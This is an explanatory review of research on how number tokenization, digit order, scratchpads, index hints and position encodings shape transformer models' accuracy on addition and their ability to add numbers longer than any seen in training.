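All but two of the wrong answers to the 400 harder problems had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The two exceptions had the wrong length or were not valid answers. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 3 that doesn't fit into the first token. The wrong digits were only slightly more likely to be off by one than by some other amount, and Singh and Strouse don't know how the error arises. They take its regularity as a sign that the model follows a systematic procedure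 instead of loosely matching the problem to similar sums in its training data. If so, the procedure isn't the general rule of addition, which gives the same answer wherever the tokens begin and end.

Accuracy did not depend on how many carries a problem had. Under both cuts, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. This digit receives the carry from the next token, so most of these errors were probably wrong carries. Carries between digits inside a token caused almost no errors.

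GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the solved examples repeated the question with commas before answering it, the model did the same and was nearly as accurate as when the question already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer was not enough. The model could evidently convert numbers from one tokenization to the other, but it had to write out the converted operands before it could use them.

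### Newer and larger models

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse assume that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4 and suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a bad cut. OpenAI had not published the sizes, so this comparison is only weak evidence that size helps.

Buckley repeated the comma test on more models in July 2024, with 300 problems each and operands between one million and one billion:

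| Model | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

All of these models cut numbers from the left except Claude 2.1, which used plain BPE. Models that did better without commas gained less from them. GPT-3.5's score of 50.3% fits the earlier error pattern. When operands are drawn evenly from this range, about half of the sums have ten digits, one more than the largest operands. A model that failed nearly all of those sums and solved nearly all the others would score about 50%. Singh and Strouse balanced the lengths of their operands, which made such sums rarer and would explain their higher figure of 75.6%.

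Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its series, scored 99% on the same problems without commas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100%. Buckley credits cutting numbers into tokens from the right. This probably helped, but the new models differed from Claude 2.1 and from their competitors in many other ways.

Commas raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7% to 96.3% on operands of 18 to 20 digits. The way numbers are cut into tokens still affected the strongest models of 2024, and the accuracy of the later GPT-5 still shows a three-digit pattern.

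### Training with different tokens

The comma test changes what a finished model reads, and that model learned from numbers cut the other way. Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would train the same model on the same data several times, with a different way of splitting numbers each time. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes an experiment of this kind. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on about 120 billion tokens each. It tested them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of whole numbers and decimals, after five solved examples:

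| Digits | Plain BPE | Three digits, left cut | Three digits, right cut | One digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The right cut beat the left cut at every length, but only by two to four points. For numbers of three or more digits, using one digit per token helped much more. This advantage did not come from training on more numbers, since all the models were trained on the same number of tokens and single digits take more tokens per number. The single-digit model was probably trained on less numerical text than the three-digit models.

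Hugging Face also switched Llama 3 8B from the left cut to the right cut without retraining, and its average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. But on sums that produced an extra token, the left cut was still slightly more accurate when the operands had a multiple of three digits, while the right cut did better at the lengths in between. Misalignment alone doesn't explain this, because the left cut misaligns the answer with the operands at those multiples of three too. Part of the reason may be that the model learned to write its answers with the left cut.

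Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, tested the size of tokens separately from their alignment by always grouping digits from the right, in ones, twos or threes. This amounts to writing numbers in base 10, 100 or 1,000. They used the Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 8,192 and 524,288 training sums with operands of up to ten digits. When the models started from random parameters, base 10 needed the least data to reach a given accuracy, and larger models did not close the gap. When the models were already pretrained, the three bases performed about equally well. Pythia's own tokenizer groups digits, so pretraining should have favoured the larger bases.

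Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of base 10 to how often the tokens appear. The largest training set contains each of the 100 pairs of digits in base 10 tens of thousands of times, but base 1,000 has a million pairs. A ten-digit number has four tokens in base 1,000, so even half a million sums contain only about two examples of each pair on average. A model can't memorize the pairs from so few examples and has to learn what tokens such as 529 and 530 have in common.

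Models can learn this for three-digit tokens, but larger tokens make it harder still. *Convergent Evolution* describes small models trained on six-digit addition. Their learned vectors reflected each number's last digit and whether the number was even when tokens had three digits, but reflected neither when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. Token size seems to matter mainly for the model's output, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026).

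Larger tokens had one advantage when Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested models on numbers longer than any in training. In base 10, an 11-digit number has 11 tokens, one more than any number in the pretrained models' training sums. These models tended to ignore the last digit. For 83186863480 + 3, one gave 8318686351, which is the sum of the first ten digits and 3. In base 1,000, an 11-digit number has four tokens, the same as a ten-digit number, and a pretrained model added 11-digit numbers to shorter ones with 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero once an operand had five tokens. The limit on length apparently depended on the number of tokens rather than digits.

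Many developers keep three-digit tokens despite these results. One reason, according to Zhou, Wang and colleagues, is that shorter sequences make a model faster and cheaper to run. They suggest that a developer can make up for the less efficient learning with more training. The benefits of well-placed cuts for a model's many tasks beyond arithmetic are also uncertain. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, compared models of 1.27 billion parameters trained with 46 different tokenizers and measured how closely each tokenizer matched the right cut. A closer match was associated with better prediction of computer code, but not significantly with success on a set of programming tasks. It was also associated with lower scores on a grammar test, which Meister attributes to the algorithm behind some of the tokenizers and not to their treatment of digits.

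### A marker for each group of three

Even when a number is cut into the right groups, the token 234 doesn't show whether it stands for 234, 234,000 or 234 million. In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes adding a marker for this to each group. 1234567 becomes "1m 234k 567", with m for millions and k for thousands. Groups after the decimal point get one or more p's, so 0.0045 becomes "0. 004p 500pp". The markers show the place value of each group of three digits, as the position tokens of 2021 did for single digits.

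There are two versions. One makes each marker a separate token, which adds only ten tokens to the vocabulary. The other merges marker and digits into a single token such as "234k", which keeps numbers short but adds 10,000 tokens. Both pad decimals with zeros, so 0.1 and 0.100 become the same tokens. This makes decimals easier to compare but hides the difference between a rough measurement and a precise one.

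Chetverina expects the markers to make training faster and more stable, but has not tested the scheme. Position tokens have worked well, which gives some reason to expect that separate markers would help. The merged version looks less promising for arithmetic, because "234k" and "234m" would start with unrelated vectors. A model would have to learn separately that 234 + 529 = 763 holds for thousands and for millions, and each token would be rarer than a plain "234". Zhou, Wang and colleagues blamed this kind of rarity for the slower learning in base 1,000.

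## What the model must write at each step

The tokenizer also sets the units in which a model writes its answer. Each token of the answer takes one pass through the network, so the form of the answer determines how much the model must compute before writing anything.

The sum 444 + 555 = 999 has no carries. If the first number becomes 445, the answer becomes 1000 and every digit changes. A model that writes the leading digit first has to choose between 9 and 1 at its first step, and the right choice depends on the units column. It has to follow the carry through all three columns in a single pass.

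In reversed order, with the units digit first, the two answers are 999 and 0001. The first digit depends only on the units column, and each later digit depends on its own column and the carry from the column before. The model can work out that carry from the previous column's operand digits and answer digit. If the operand digits sum to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, there isn't. If they sum to 9, there is a carry only if one came into that column, in which case the answer digit is 0 instead of 9. Zhou and colleagues compare this answer digit to a built-in scratchpad.

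Writing the leading digit first is harder, but a transformer can do it because attention can reach all the columns at once. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program for each order in a simple language of transformer operations. Their program for the usual order, leading digit first, works but is much longer than the one for reversed order.

### How random sums hide the difficulty

A column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits sum to 9. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs do, so the probability is 1/10 for one column and 10^-k for k neighbouring columns. Long carry chains are therefore very rare in random sums.

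A model could take a shortcut by checking only the three columns to the right of the digit it is writing and assuming that no carry arrives from further away. It would write a wrong digit only when each of those columns sums to 9 and a carry reaches them, which happens about once in 2,000 digits. It would get more than 99.6% of random ten-digit sums right but fail on 4444444445 + 5555555555.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports measured chain lengths that fit this calculation. Chains of up to four columns covered 99.8% of cases, and four-column chains occurred in about 8 of every 10,000 random five-digit sums. Three-digit tokens make visible chains rarer, since a pair of tokens passes on an incoming carry only if it sums to 999, which happens once in a thousand pairs.

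Zhou and colleagues trained models on random sums with a matching label before each digit. The models could then add random numbers longer than any in training, whether they wrote the answer's leading digit first or last. On sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000, models that wrote the leading digit first failed completely beyond their training lengths, while most of those that wrote it last added 50-digit numbers perfectly once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits.

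The researchers then changed the training data so that every chain length was equally likely. With this change, models that wrote the leading digit first also handled long chains in numbers longer than any in training. Their earlier failure therefore came partly from training on random sums, which rarely required checking more than a few digits to the right.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a milder failure. Its models trained on sums of up to ten digits, then on sums of up to 19 digits that they had generated themselves. On sums with a chain of 20 carries, the reversed-order model remained nearly perfect and the other model scored 80%. A model using the three-column shortcut would get all of these sums wrong. But a model could also pass this test by writing a carry for any long run of columns summing to 9, and that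 model would get 444 + 555 wrong.

### Plain, reversed and step-by-step answers

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of writing the answer. They trained networks of about 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using one token per character. In two of the four ways, the model writes intermediate working, called a scratchpad, before its final answer.

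| Form | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Training sums needed for 100% | Tokens per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Just over 85% accurate after 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 594 | About 2,500 to somewhat over 4,000 | 15 |
| Short scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every step spelled out, then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

Reversed order took the least training to learn when measured in tokens instead of sums. It needed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for the short scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one. The range for reversed order reflects two different figures in the paper.

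Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of reversed order with two lemmas. Any method that writes the leading digit first needs access to every operand digit from the start, while a method that writes the units first needs only two digits and a carry at each step. Their results for numbers of 5, 7 and 10 digits fit this account. The plain form needed more training sums as the numbers grew longer, while the other three forms needed about the same number at each length.

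The comparison is slightly unfair to the plain form, though. The reversed examples began and ended with a dollar sign, which Lee and colleagues used instead of padding numbers with zeros. Padding had improved both orders in earlier trials, but the plain form got neither padding nor dollar signs, which may explain some of the gap.

Lee and colleagues also tested what the models relied on by replacing the first two digits of a three-digit answer with wrong ones and letting the model write the third. The reversed-order model writes the hundreds digit third. That digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than one, so the model still added the correct column and its only errors were in the carry.

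The plain model's third digit is the units digit, which depends only on the two units digits in the question. The model wrote it correctly 50% of the time. It had apparently learned to use irrelevant earlier answer digits, although the wrong digits also put it in a situation that never occurred in training.

Reversed order did not lead models to learn a general rule either. When Lee and colleagues trained a reversed-order model on only one-digit and three-digit numbers, it could not add two-digit numbers. In the 2021 experiments, reversed order even lowered T5's accuracy on numbers longer than any in training.

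The results for pretrained models are also mixed. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,000 examples. The scores for the largest, Davinci, were:

| Form | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that reversed order and the short scratchpad hurt GPT-3's subtraction because the model had to unlearn the usual way of writing it. But both forms helped with addition, which GPT-3 had presumably seen just as often in the usual order.

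Reversed order can also slow learning. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same size on sums of four three-digit numbers, and the networks learned faster with the plain form. In both orders, they learned the leading digit first and worked down towards the units. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training a reversed-order network on the leading digit, it never learned the other three. This is surprising because the units digit comes first in reversed order and does not depend on the leading digit.

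Their explanation is that networks first learn the easiest correlations in the data. A large leading digit in one operand makes a large total more likely, but one operand's units digit gives no information about the answer's units digit without those of the other operands. Lower digits become easier to predict once the model can roughly predict the carries. The difference from Lee and colleagues' results may be due to the number of operands, since a column of four digits has 10,000 combinations, compared with 100 for a column of two.

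### One token or three

The size of the answer's tokens also affects how much the model has to compute at each step. If 578 is a single token, the model has to compute all three digits in one pass. Training then treats 579 as a wrong token and gives no credit for its two correct digits. If each digit is its own token, training corrects each one separately.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann call this effect output supervision in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). To separate it from the effect of how the model reads the question, they trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition with answers of at most 999. The models read each number as either three digits or one token, and wrote the answer in either form. All numbers had their digits reversed.

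There were 180 training runs for each of the four combinations, with different settings and random starting values. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models for each combination on 500 sums kept out of training:

| Question | Answer | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | One token | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
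| One token per number | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| One token per number | One token | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Compared with the last row, splitting the answer into digits raises average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, and splitting the question into digits raises it by 13.6. Either change alone removes at least nine-tenths of the errors. These averages therefore do not support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the form of the answer drives the differences and the form of the question hardly matters.

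The training curves support their conclusion better. With the settings they highlight, models that wrote the answer as digits learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote it as one token did not, regardless of how they read the question. So the form of the answer seems to affect how often training succeeds. But the best runs show that a model can learn to write the answer as one token if it can read the digits of the question.

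The last row also suggests why reading digits helps. Nearly all the wrong answers in that row have a wrong units digit, the one digit that needs no carry. The models had apparently learned the rough size of each number better than its last digit. A model that reads whole numbers as tokens has to learn from examples which digit each of a thousand tokens ends in, while a model that reads digits sees the last digit directly.

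When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers in the usual order, the form of the answer did matter more than the form of the question. The four best models for each combination of question and answer formats averaged 100% accuracy when they wrote digits, however they read the question. Those that wrote the answer as one token averaged about 96% if they read digits and 90% if they did not.

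However, small gaps in either experiment mean little. If every number is a single token, the order of its digits doesn't affect the task, because a token is only a label. Yet the average for that combination was 85% in one experiment and 90% in the other.

The researchers also trained probes to read each answer digit from the model's activations at the equals sign. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time in reversed order, the probes recovered only the units digit. Their accuracy for the tens and hundreds was close to the 10% expected from guessing. In models that wrote the whole answer as one token, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The models seem to compute only what the next token requires, although a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

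In the usual order, the next token requires more. The leading digit depends on carries from the columns to its right, so a model has to do some of the work for later digits before it writes the first. The probes found traces of this work:

| How the model reads the question | Second answer digit, reversed order | Second answer digit, usual order | Third answer digit, reversed order | Third answer digit, usual order |
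|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| One token per number | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

All of these models wrote their answers in digits. Those that also read digits added perfectly in the usual order, even though the probes rarely recovered the later digits. This is possible because the lower columns affect the leading digit only through their carry, which a model can know without knowing their digits. Training rewards working out that carry only indirectly, through the correct leading digit. In most random sums, a model can get that digit right by looking only a few columns to the right.

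### Written working and its cost

A scratchpad spreads the computation over more tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe it as turning a problem of n successive steps into n predictions of one step each. The model writes down each carry and can read it back later, so it never has to compute a long chain of steps in one pass.

A model's accuracy depends on which steps it writes. Lee and colleagues tried two detailed scratchpads for subtraction. The first began by comparing the two numbers and swapping them if the second was larger, as a person might. The other subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. The model did much worse with the first, and most of its errors came from misjudging which number was larger. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that a badly chosen scratchpad made it harder for a model to find the most common symbol in a list.

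Models may also learn to ignore the working. When Lee and colleagues filled the short scratchpad with random digits and carries but kept the final answers correct, the model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. Correct working therefore helps a model learn from fewer examples, but the final answer may not depend on it.

Learning to write out the steps of addition does not guarantee that a model can apply them to numbers longer than those it was trained on. A model that Lee and colleagues trained on detailed scratchpads for numbers of up to three digits could not add 8465 and 3541. It copied them as 846 and 351, added those three columns correctly and answered 1197. Even when the researchers supplied all the correct working, the model answered 1206 instead of 12006.

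Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad to avoid such failures. They took the idea from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each line of a Turing Program copies the previous line with a few small changes. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

| Line | Column being added | Carry to the next column | Answer so far |
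|---|---|---|---|
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 | 0 | 63 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 | 0 | 463 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 | 0 | 4463 |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding. The next line drops that column, so the current digits are always at the ends of the two numbers. The ^ sign shows that the second number has no digits left. The model never has to count places, and its final answer is in the usual order.

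Hou and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on numbers up to 50 digits long, and it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. They used a position encoding that limits some attention heads to the last few tokens and was already known to help models copy long strings. Accuracy on longer numbers still varied considerably between training runs.

They also proved that a program made of transformer operations can carry out such steps reliably if no run of symbols of a certain length occurs twice in the text it copies. Random numbers usually meet this condition if the run is long enough, but a number such as 2222222222 does not. In tests by Qian and colleagues, T5 had trouble copying numbers of this kind.

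In this format, each line repeats the remaining digits of both numbers and the answer so far, so the length of the working grows with the square of the number of digits. Adding two 50-digit numbers takes roughly 4,000 symbols, and adding two 100-digit numbers takes more than 15,000. The model doesn't need to attend to all of this text at once. Hou and colleagues let it attend to only the latest 500 tokens, which is enough for two successive lines of a 100-digit sum.

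The model must write every line accurately because it copies any mistake into later lines. If errors are independent, getting 98% of 100-digit sums right means making about one mistake in 750,000 symbols. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their written steps can be "very long and cumbersome" and present the results as evidence of what transformers can learn, rather than as a practical way to add.

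## Adding numbers longer than any seen in training

A Turing Program repeats most of the sum for every column. Position tokens cost only one label per digit, and in principle they should work at any length, since a model that can add the two digits labelled "10e1" should be able to do the same with the two labelled "10e59". Nogueira and colleagues tested this by training T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits and testing it on numbers of up to 60, about 90% of which had the full 60 digits:

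| Parameters in the model | Addition, usual order | Addition, reversed | Subtraction, usual order | Subtraction, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0% | 64.1% | 0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% | 37.3% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 86.5% |

When the training numbers went up to 60 digits, all four models scored at least 99.8% on addition. When the test numbers were ten digits longer than any in training, the largest model's accuracy fell very little, while the smallest model's fell almost to zero. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size, though, since the 220-million-parameter model was about twice as accurate as the 770-million-parameter one. This gap may be due to chance, because changing the random seed that generated the training data moved accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points, which could have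 closed most of it.

Accuracy on longer sums depended heavily on the range of lengths in training. The three larger models all scored zero on 20-digit sums after training on numbers of up to 15 digits. More data did not make up for a short range. A 770-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers, whether it had 100,000, 1 million or 10 million examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites this plateau to argue that length generalization needs a separate theory, because the usual scaling laws predict a model's loss but not how well it will do on longer inputs.

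Accuracy within the training range always reached 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers could start to fall as training continued. The step at which it began to fall varied widely between runs that differed only in their seed, and Nogueira and colleagues could not find the cause.

They were also surprised that reversed order did worse, since it makes each digit easier to compute. They suspected that the model tended to end its answer after the highest place it had seen in training. In the usual order, it has to write a label such as "10e60" at the start, which commits it to a length. They later rejected early stopping as the general cause of failure, but the failed answer they printed was in the usual order. Early stopping could still explain the zeros in reversed order. (In reviewing this work, Zhou and colleagues wrote that it found partial success only with 3 billion parameters and reversed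 order. The table shows that the usual order did better at every size.)

### Labels that are missing from the training data

Nogueira and colleagues printed an incorrect answer from a 770-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and tested on 60. The model counted down correctly from the label "10e60" to "10e38", then skipped to "10e27" and counted down correctly to "10e0". Its answer had 51 digits instead of 61 because it left out the ten from "10e37" to "10e28". The researchers saw the same kind of skip with other model sizes, amounts of data and ranges of length.

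The sum of two 30-digit numbers has at most 31 digits, so "10e30" was the highest label in this model's training sums. The model had therefore written 23 labels in a row that never appeared in training before it switched to one that did. That label differs from the correct one by a single character. One printed answer can't establish the cause, but the model seems to have reverted to labels from its training.

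A label such as "10e59" is only useful if the model has learned to match it with the other "10e59" in the question and to follow it with "10e58". It can't learn either from sums of up to 30 digits. If each label were a single new token, the vector for "10e59" would keep its random starting values and carry no useful information. T5's tokenizer presumably splits "10e59" into pieces that the model learned in pretraining, such as "10" and "59". This would explain how T5 could count down from "10e60" at all, and how the largest model handled ten new labels. But the scheme ties each label to one place value, so longer numbers always require new labels.

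Qian and colleagues found the same limit when they used letters as labels. They trained models on sums of up to five digits and tested them on up to 30. The letters helped within the training range but not much beyond it, although they did help T5 copy longer runs of a repeated digit. Their most elaborate scheme labelled every number in the written working and marked where each copied digit came from. For 11 + 25, the model wrote the two units digits as "S[A] 1" and "T[A] 5", with A for units and B for tens. It labelled the carries and the digits of the result in the same way. With this scheme, T5 scored 100% on sums of up to five digits and 0% on sums of six to ten. In one six-digit sum, it added five columns and then wrote the result without adding the sixth. Training on sums of up to ten digits raised the limit only to ten digits.

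Without labels, models also made mistakes when random numbers contained repeated patterns. T5 trained on copying up to five random digits could usually copy seven, but it shortened patterns such as 6 0 6 0 6 5 to 6 0 6 5. GPT-3, given four examples in its prompt, copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly but failed on runs of more than about 30 identical digits.

Qian and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on 30-digit sums with another method, which they call a tutor. The model writes only a series of actions, such as "move left", "not at the end" and "add", while a program moves a cursor along the operands and adds the digits under it. Training on fifteen examples of up to five digits was enough, because the model has to learn only a short loop of actions that is the same at every length. But the program does both the aligning and the adding, so the result gives little evidence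 about whether a transformer can learn to do them.

### Index hints

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which are labels not tied to a particular place value. They wrote 54 + 37 = 91 as "a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1", or as "a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9" with the answer reversed. Within a sum, digits with the same place value share a label, and the labels follow a fixed order. During training, the labels start at a random point in a longer list, so the same sum could also appear as "q5r4 + q3r7 = q9r1".

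In reversed order, a model can write the answer to "a5b4 + a3b7 =" as follows:

| The model writes | How it can work this out |
|---|---|
| b | It is the last label in the question |
| 1 | The digits after the two earlier b's are 4 and 7, which sum to 11 |
| a | It comes just before b in the list of labels |
| 9 | The digits after the two earlier a's are 5 and 3, and the last column gave a carry |
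| End of answer | a is the first label in the question |

Most of these steps involve finding an earlier copy of the current token and reading what follows it. Researchers call the part of a transformer that does this an induction head, and even small models reliably learn to do this.

Random starting points make the labels in long inputs familiar to the model. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, used a list of 102 labels and trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. A 40-digit number can start at about 60 different points in that list, so over many sums the model encounters every label and learns their order, even though it never encounters more than about 40 at once. A 100-digit number needs nearly the whole list, but all of its labels have appeared in training.

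Index hints have the same drawback as position tokens. A program has to write them into the question, so the program does the alignment and the model only has to use it. Zhou and colleagues padded the operands with zeros to the same length and added one more zero in front, so the model never had to work out whether the answer would be longer than the operands. Hints also double the number of tokens, to about 600 for a 100-digit sum. Later methods, such as the position coupling in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, avoid the extra tokens by putting the shared labels into the position encoding.

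### Programs that a transformer can learn

Zhou and colleagues arrived at index hints by asking which procedures are simple for a transformer. They started from RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can change each element separately, as the small network at each position in a transformer does. It can also have each position select earlier positions that meet some condition and average their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line can be computed in at most one layer.

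RASP-L is a more restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations a transformer could carry out in theory but would struggle to learn. Its ordinary variables are small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first, or step from a position to the next or previous one, but it can't add or divide positions.

The researchers conjecture that a transformer that has mastered its training data is likely to succeed on longer inputs if the task meets three conditions:

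1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how to do it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The idea behind this is that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data.

Ordinary addition fails the second condition. Suppose the question is two n-digit numbers, written one after the other. The usual program divides the length of the question by two to find n, then works from right to left, adding the digit at position i to the digit at position n + i for each i. RASP-L does not allow the division, the loop or the use of a computed number as a position. With index hints, the program can instead look for a token that equals the current label, which needs no arithmetic on positions. Reversed order then lets it handle carries one column at a time.

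Without hints, the models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues had packed many sums into each training sequence and shifted them by random amounts so that training reached every position, which means untrained position vectors can't explain the failure. This failure is therefore stronger evidence than most earlier ones that the real obstacle is finding the right digits.

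Other tasks fit the conjecture too. Models trained on copying up to 40 tokens could copy 50 perfectly if all the tokens were different, but they failed if there were only two kinds of token. When every token is different, the model can find its place by looking for the token it has just written, but when tokens repeat, it has to keep track of positions. Index hints make digits more like unique tokens, because each label occurs only once in each number.

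The third condition also fits the 2021 model that trained mostly on 60-digit numbers and failed on shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that models trained to count from one number to another could not count over longer ranges if all the training sequences had the same length.

The conjecture has acknowledged limits. It does not predict how far beyond the training lengths a model will succeed, and the shortest program for a task is probably too hard to find in general. It also does not imply that trained models contain anything like the programs. Using it to predict failure is difficult in practice, because not having found a short program does not prove that none exists.

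### Random sums and the longest carries

The third condition also matters for carries. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, models trained on random sums could not follow the longest carry chains at lengths beyond those in training if the models wrote the leading digit first.

The conjecture suggests that training favours a program that looks only a few columns to the right, because it fits nearly all random sums and is shorter than one that follows a carry of any length. When the digits are written in reverse order, the correct program is already short.

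Varying the carry chains in the training data removed this failure. The researchers picked a random length for each chain, from zero up to the length of the first number, placed the chain somewhere in that number, and then chose a second number that would produce it.

About half of 40-digit sums made this way have a chain of at least 20 columns. The longest chains in the 50-digit test were still longer than any in training, so the models had not just learned to handle a fixed set of chain lengths.

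### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou and colleagues trained models to add numbers about one and a half times as long as any seen in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues reached two and a half times the training length. They trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, and their best model added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy.

They combined index hints and reversed order with two changes to the position encoding. One was an encoding called FIRE, which adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens:

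$$\text{adjustment} = f\left(\frac{\log(1 + c\,d)}{\log(1 + c \max(i, L))}\right)$$

Here i is the position of the later token, d is its distance from the earlier one, f is a small learned network, and c and L are learned numbers. The fraction never exceeds 1 at any text length, so a longer sum does not give the network values outside its training range. The other change gave tokens random position numbers during training. These numbers keep the order of the tokens but come from a range larger than the number of positions in any test sum.

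With three other ways of handling position, including RoPE and no encoding, even the best models became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits. Index hints were just as important. Without them, no method worked well on sums longer than those in training, and models with FIRE or no encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within their training range.

Models trained without hints on numbers of up to ten digits made mistakes that show what the hints were for. On 11-digit sums, they often used a digit next to the one they should have added. The researchers tried to prevent this by writing matching digits side by side, starting with the two units digits, then the two tens digits, and so on. This did not help, because the models then put digits in the wrong place in the answer. Models evidently have to line up the operands with the answer as well as with each other. Singh and Strouse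 found much the same with GPT-3.5 and three-digit tokens.

The 98% figure is from the best of ten runs. The runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They all reached almost zero training loss and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. In another test, with three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data, the ordering also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with most orderings. Accuracy on long numbers also went up and down during training.

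Exact match exaggerates some of this variation. On 100-digit sums, a model with 99% of digits right would score about 36% if its errors were independent. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit, and errors were about equally common in columns with and without a carry. In most of the weaker runs, the model therefore seems to have used a method that works at 100 digits but makes occasional errors. This explanation fits the two failed runs less well.

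Performance on short numbers does not show which training runs will succeed on long ones, so the only way to find the good runs is to test them on long numbers. Networks that agreed on every sum of up to 40 digits gave different answers on longer ones, so the training data did not determine which procedure they learned.

### What can be proved about addition

RASP-L is too informal to support proofs. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a more precise language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many earlier tokens meet a condition and compares these counts. It can use positions only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or at every third token.

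An idealized learner provably succeeds on longer inputs if a C-RASP program can do the task. For each length n, this learner chooses from the transformers that are correct on every input of length up to n/2. It picks one that is nearly as simple as possible by a measure that penalizes extra layers, high numerical precision and attention between distant positions, among other things. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of length up to n. This guarantee does not directly apply to real training, which sees only a sample of short inputs and does not search for the simplest model.

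Addition of numbers of any length is outside the class of tasks with this guarantee. Suppose one person holds the first half of the input and another holds the second half. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a transformer limited in the same way, the second person needs a message of only about C log N bits from the first to work out everything the transformer computes on the second half. Here N is the length of each half, and C does not depend on N. But if each person holds one operand, the second person needs every digit of the first operand to write the sum, which takes about 3.3 bits per digit. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles the bits needed but adds only a fixed amount to C log N, so for long enough numbers, C log N bits are too few.

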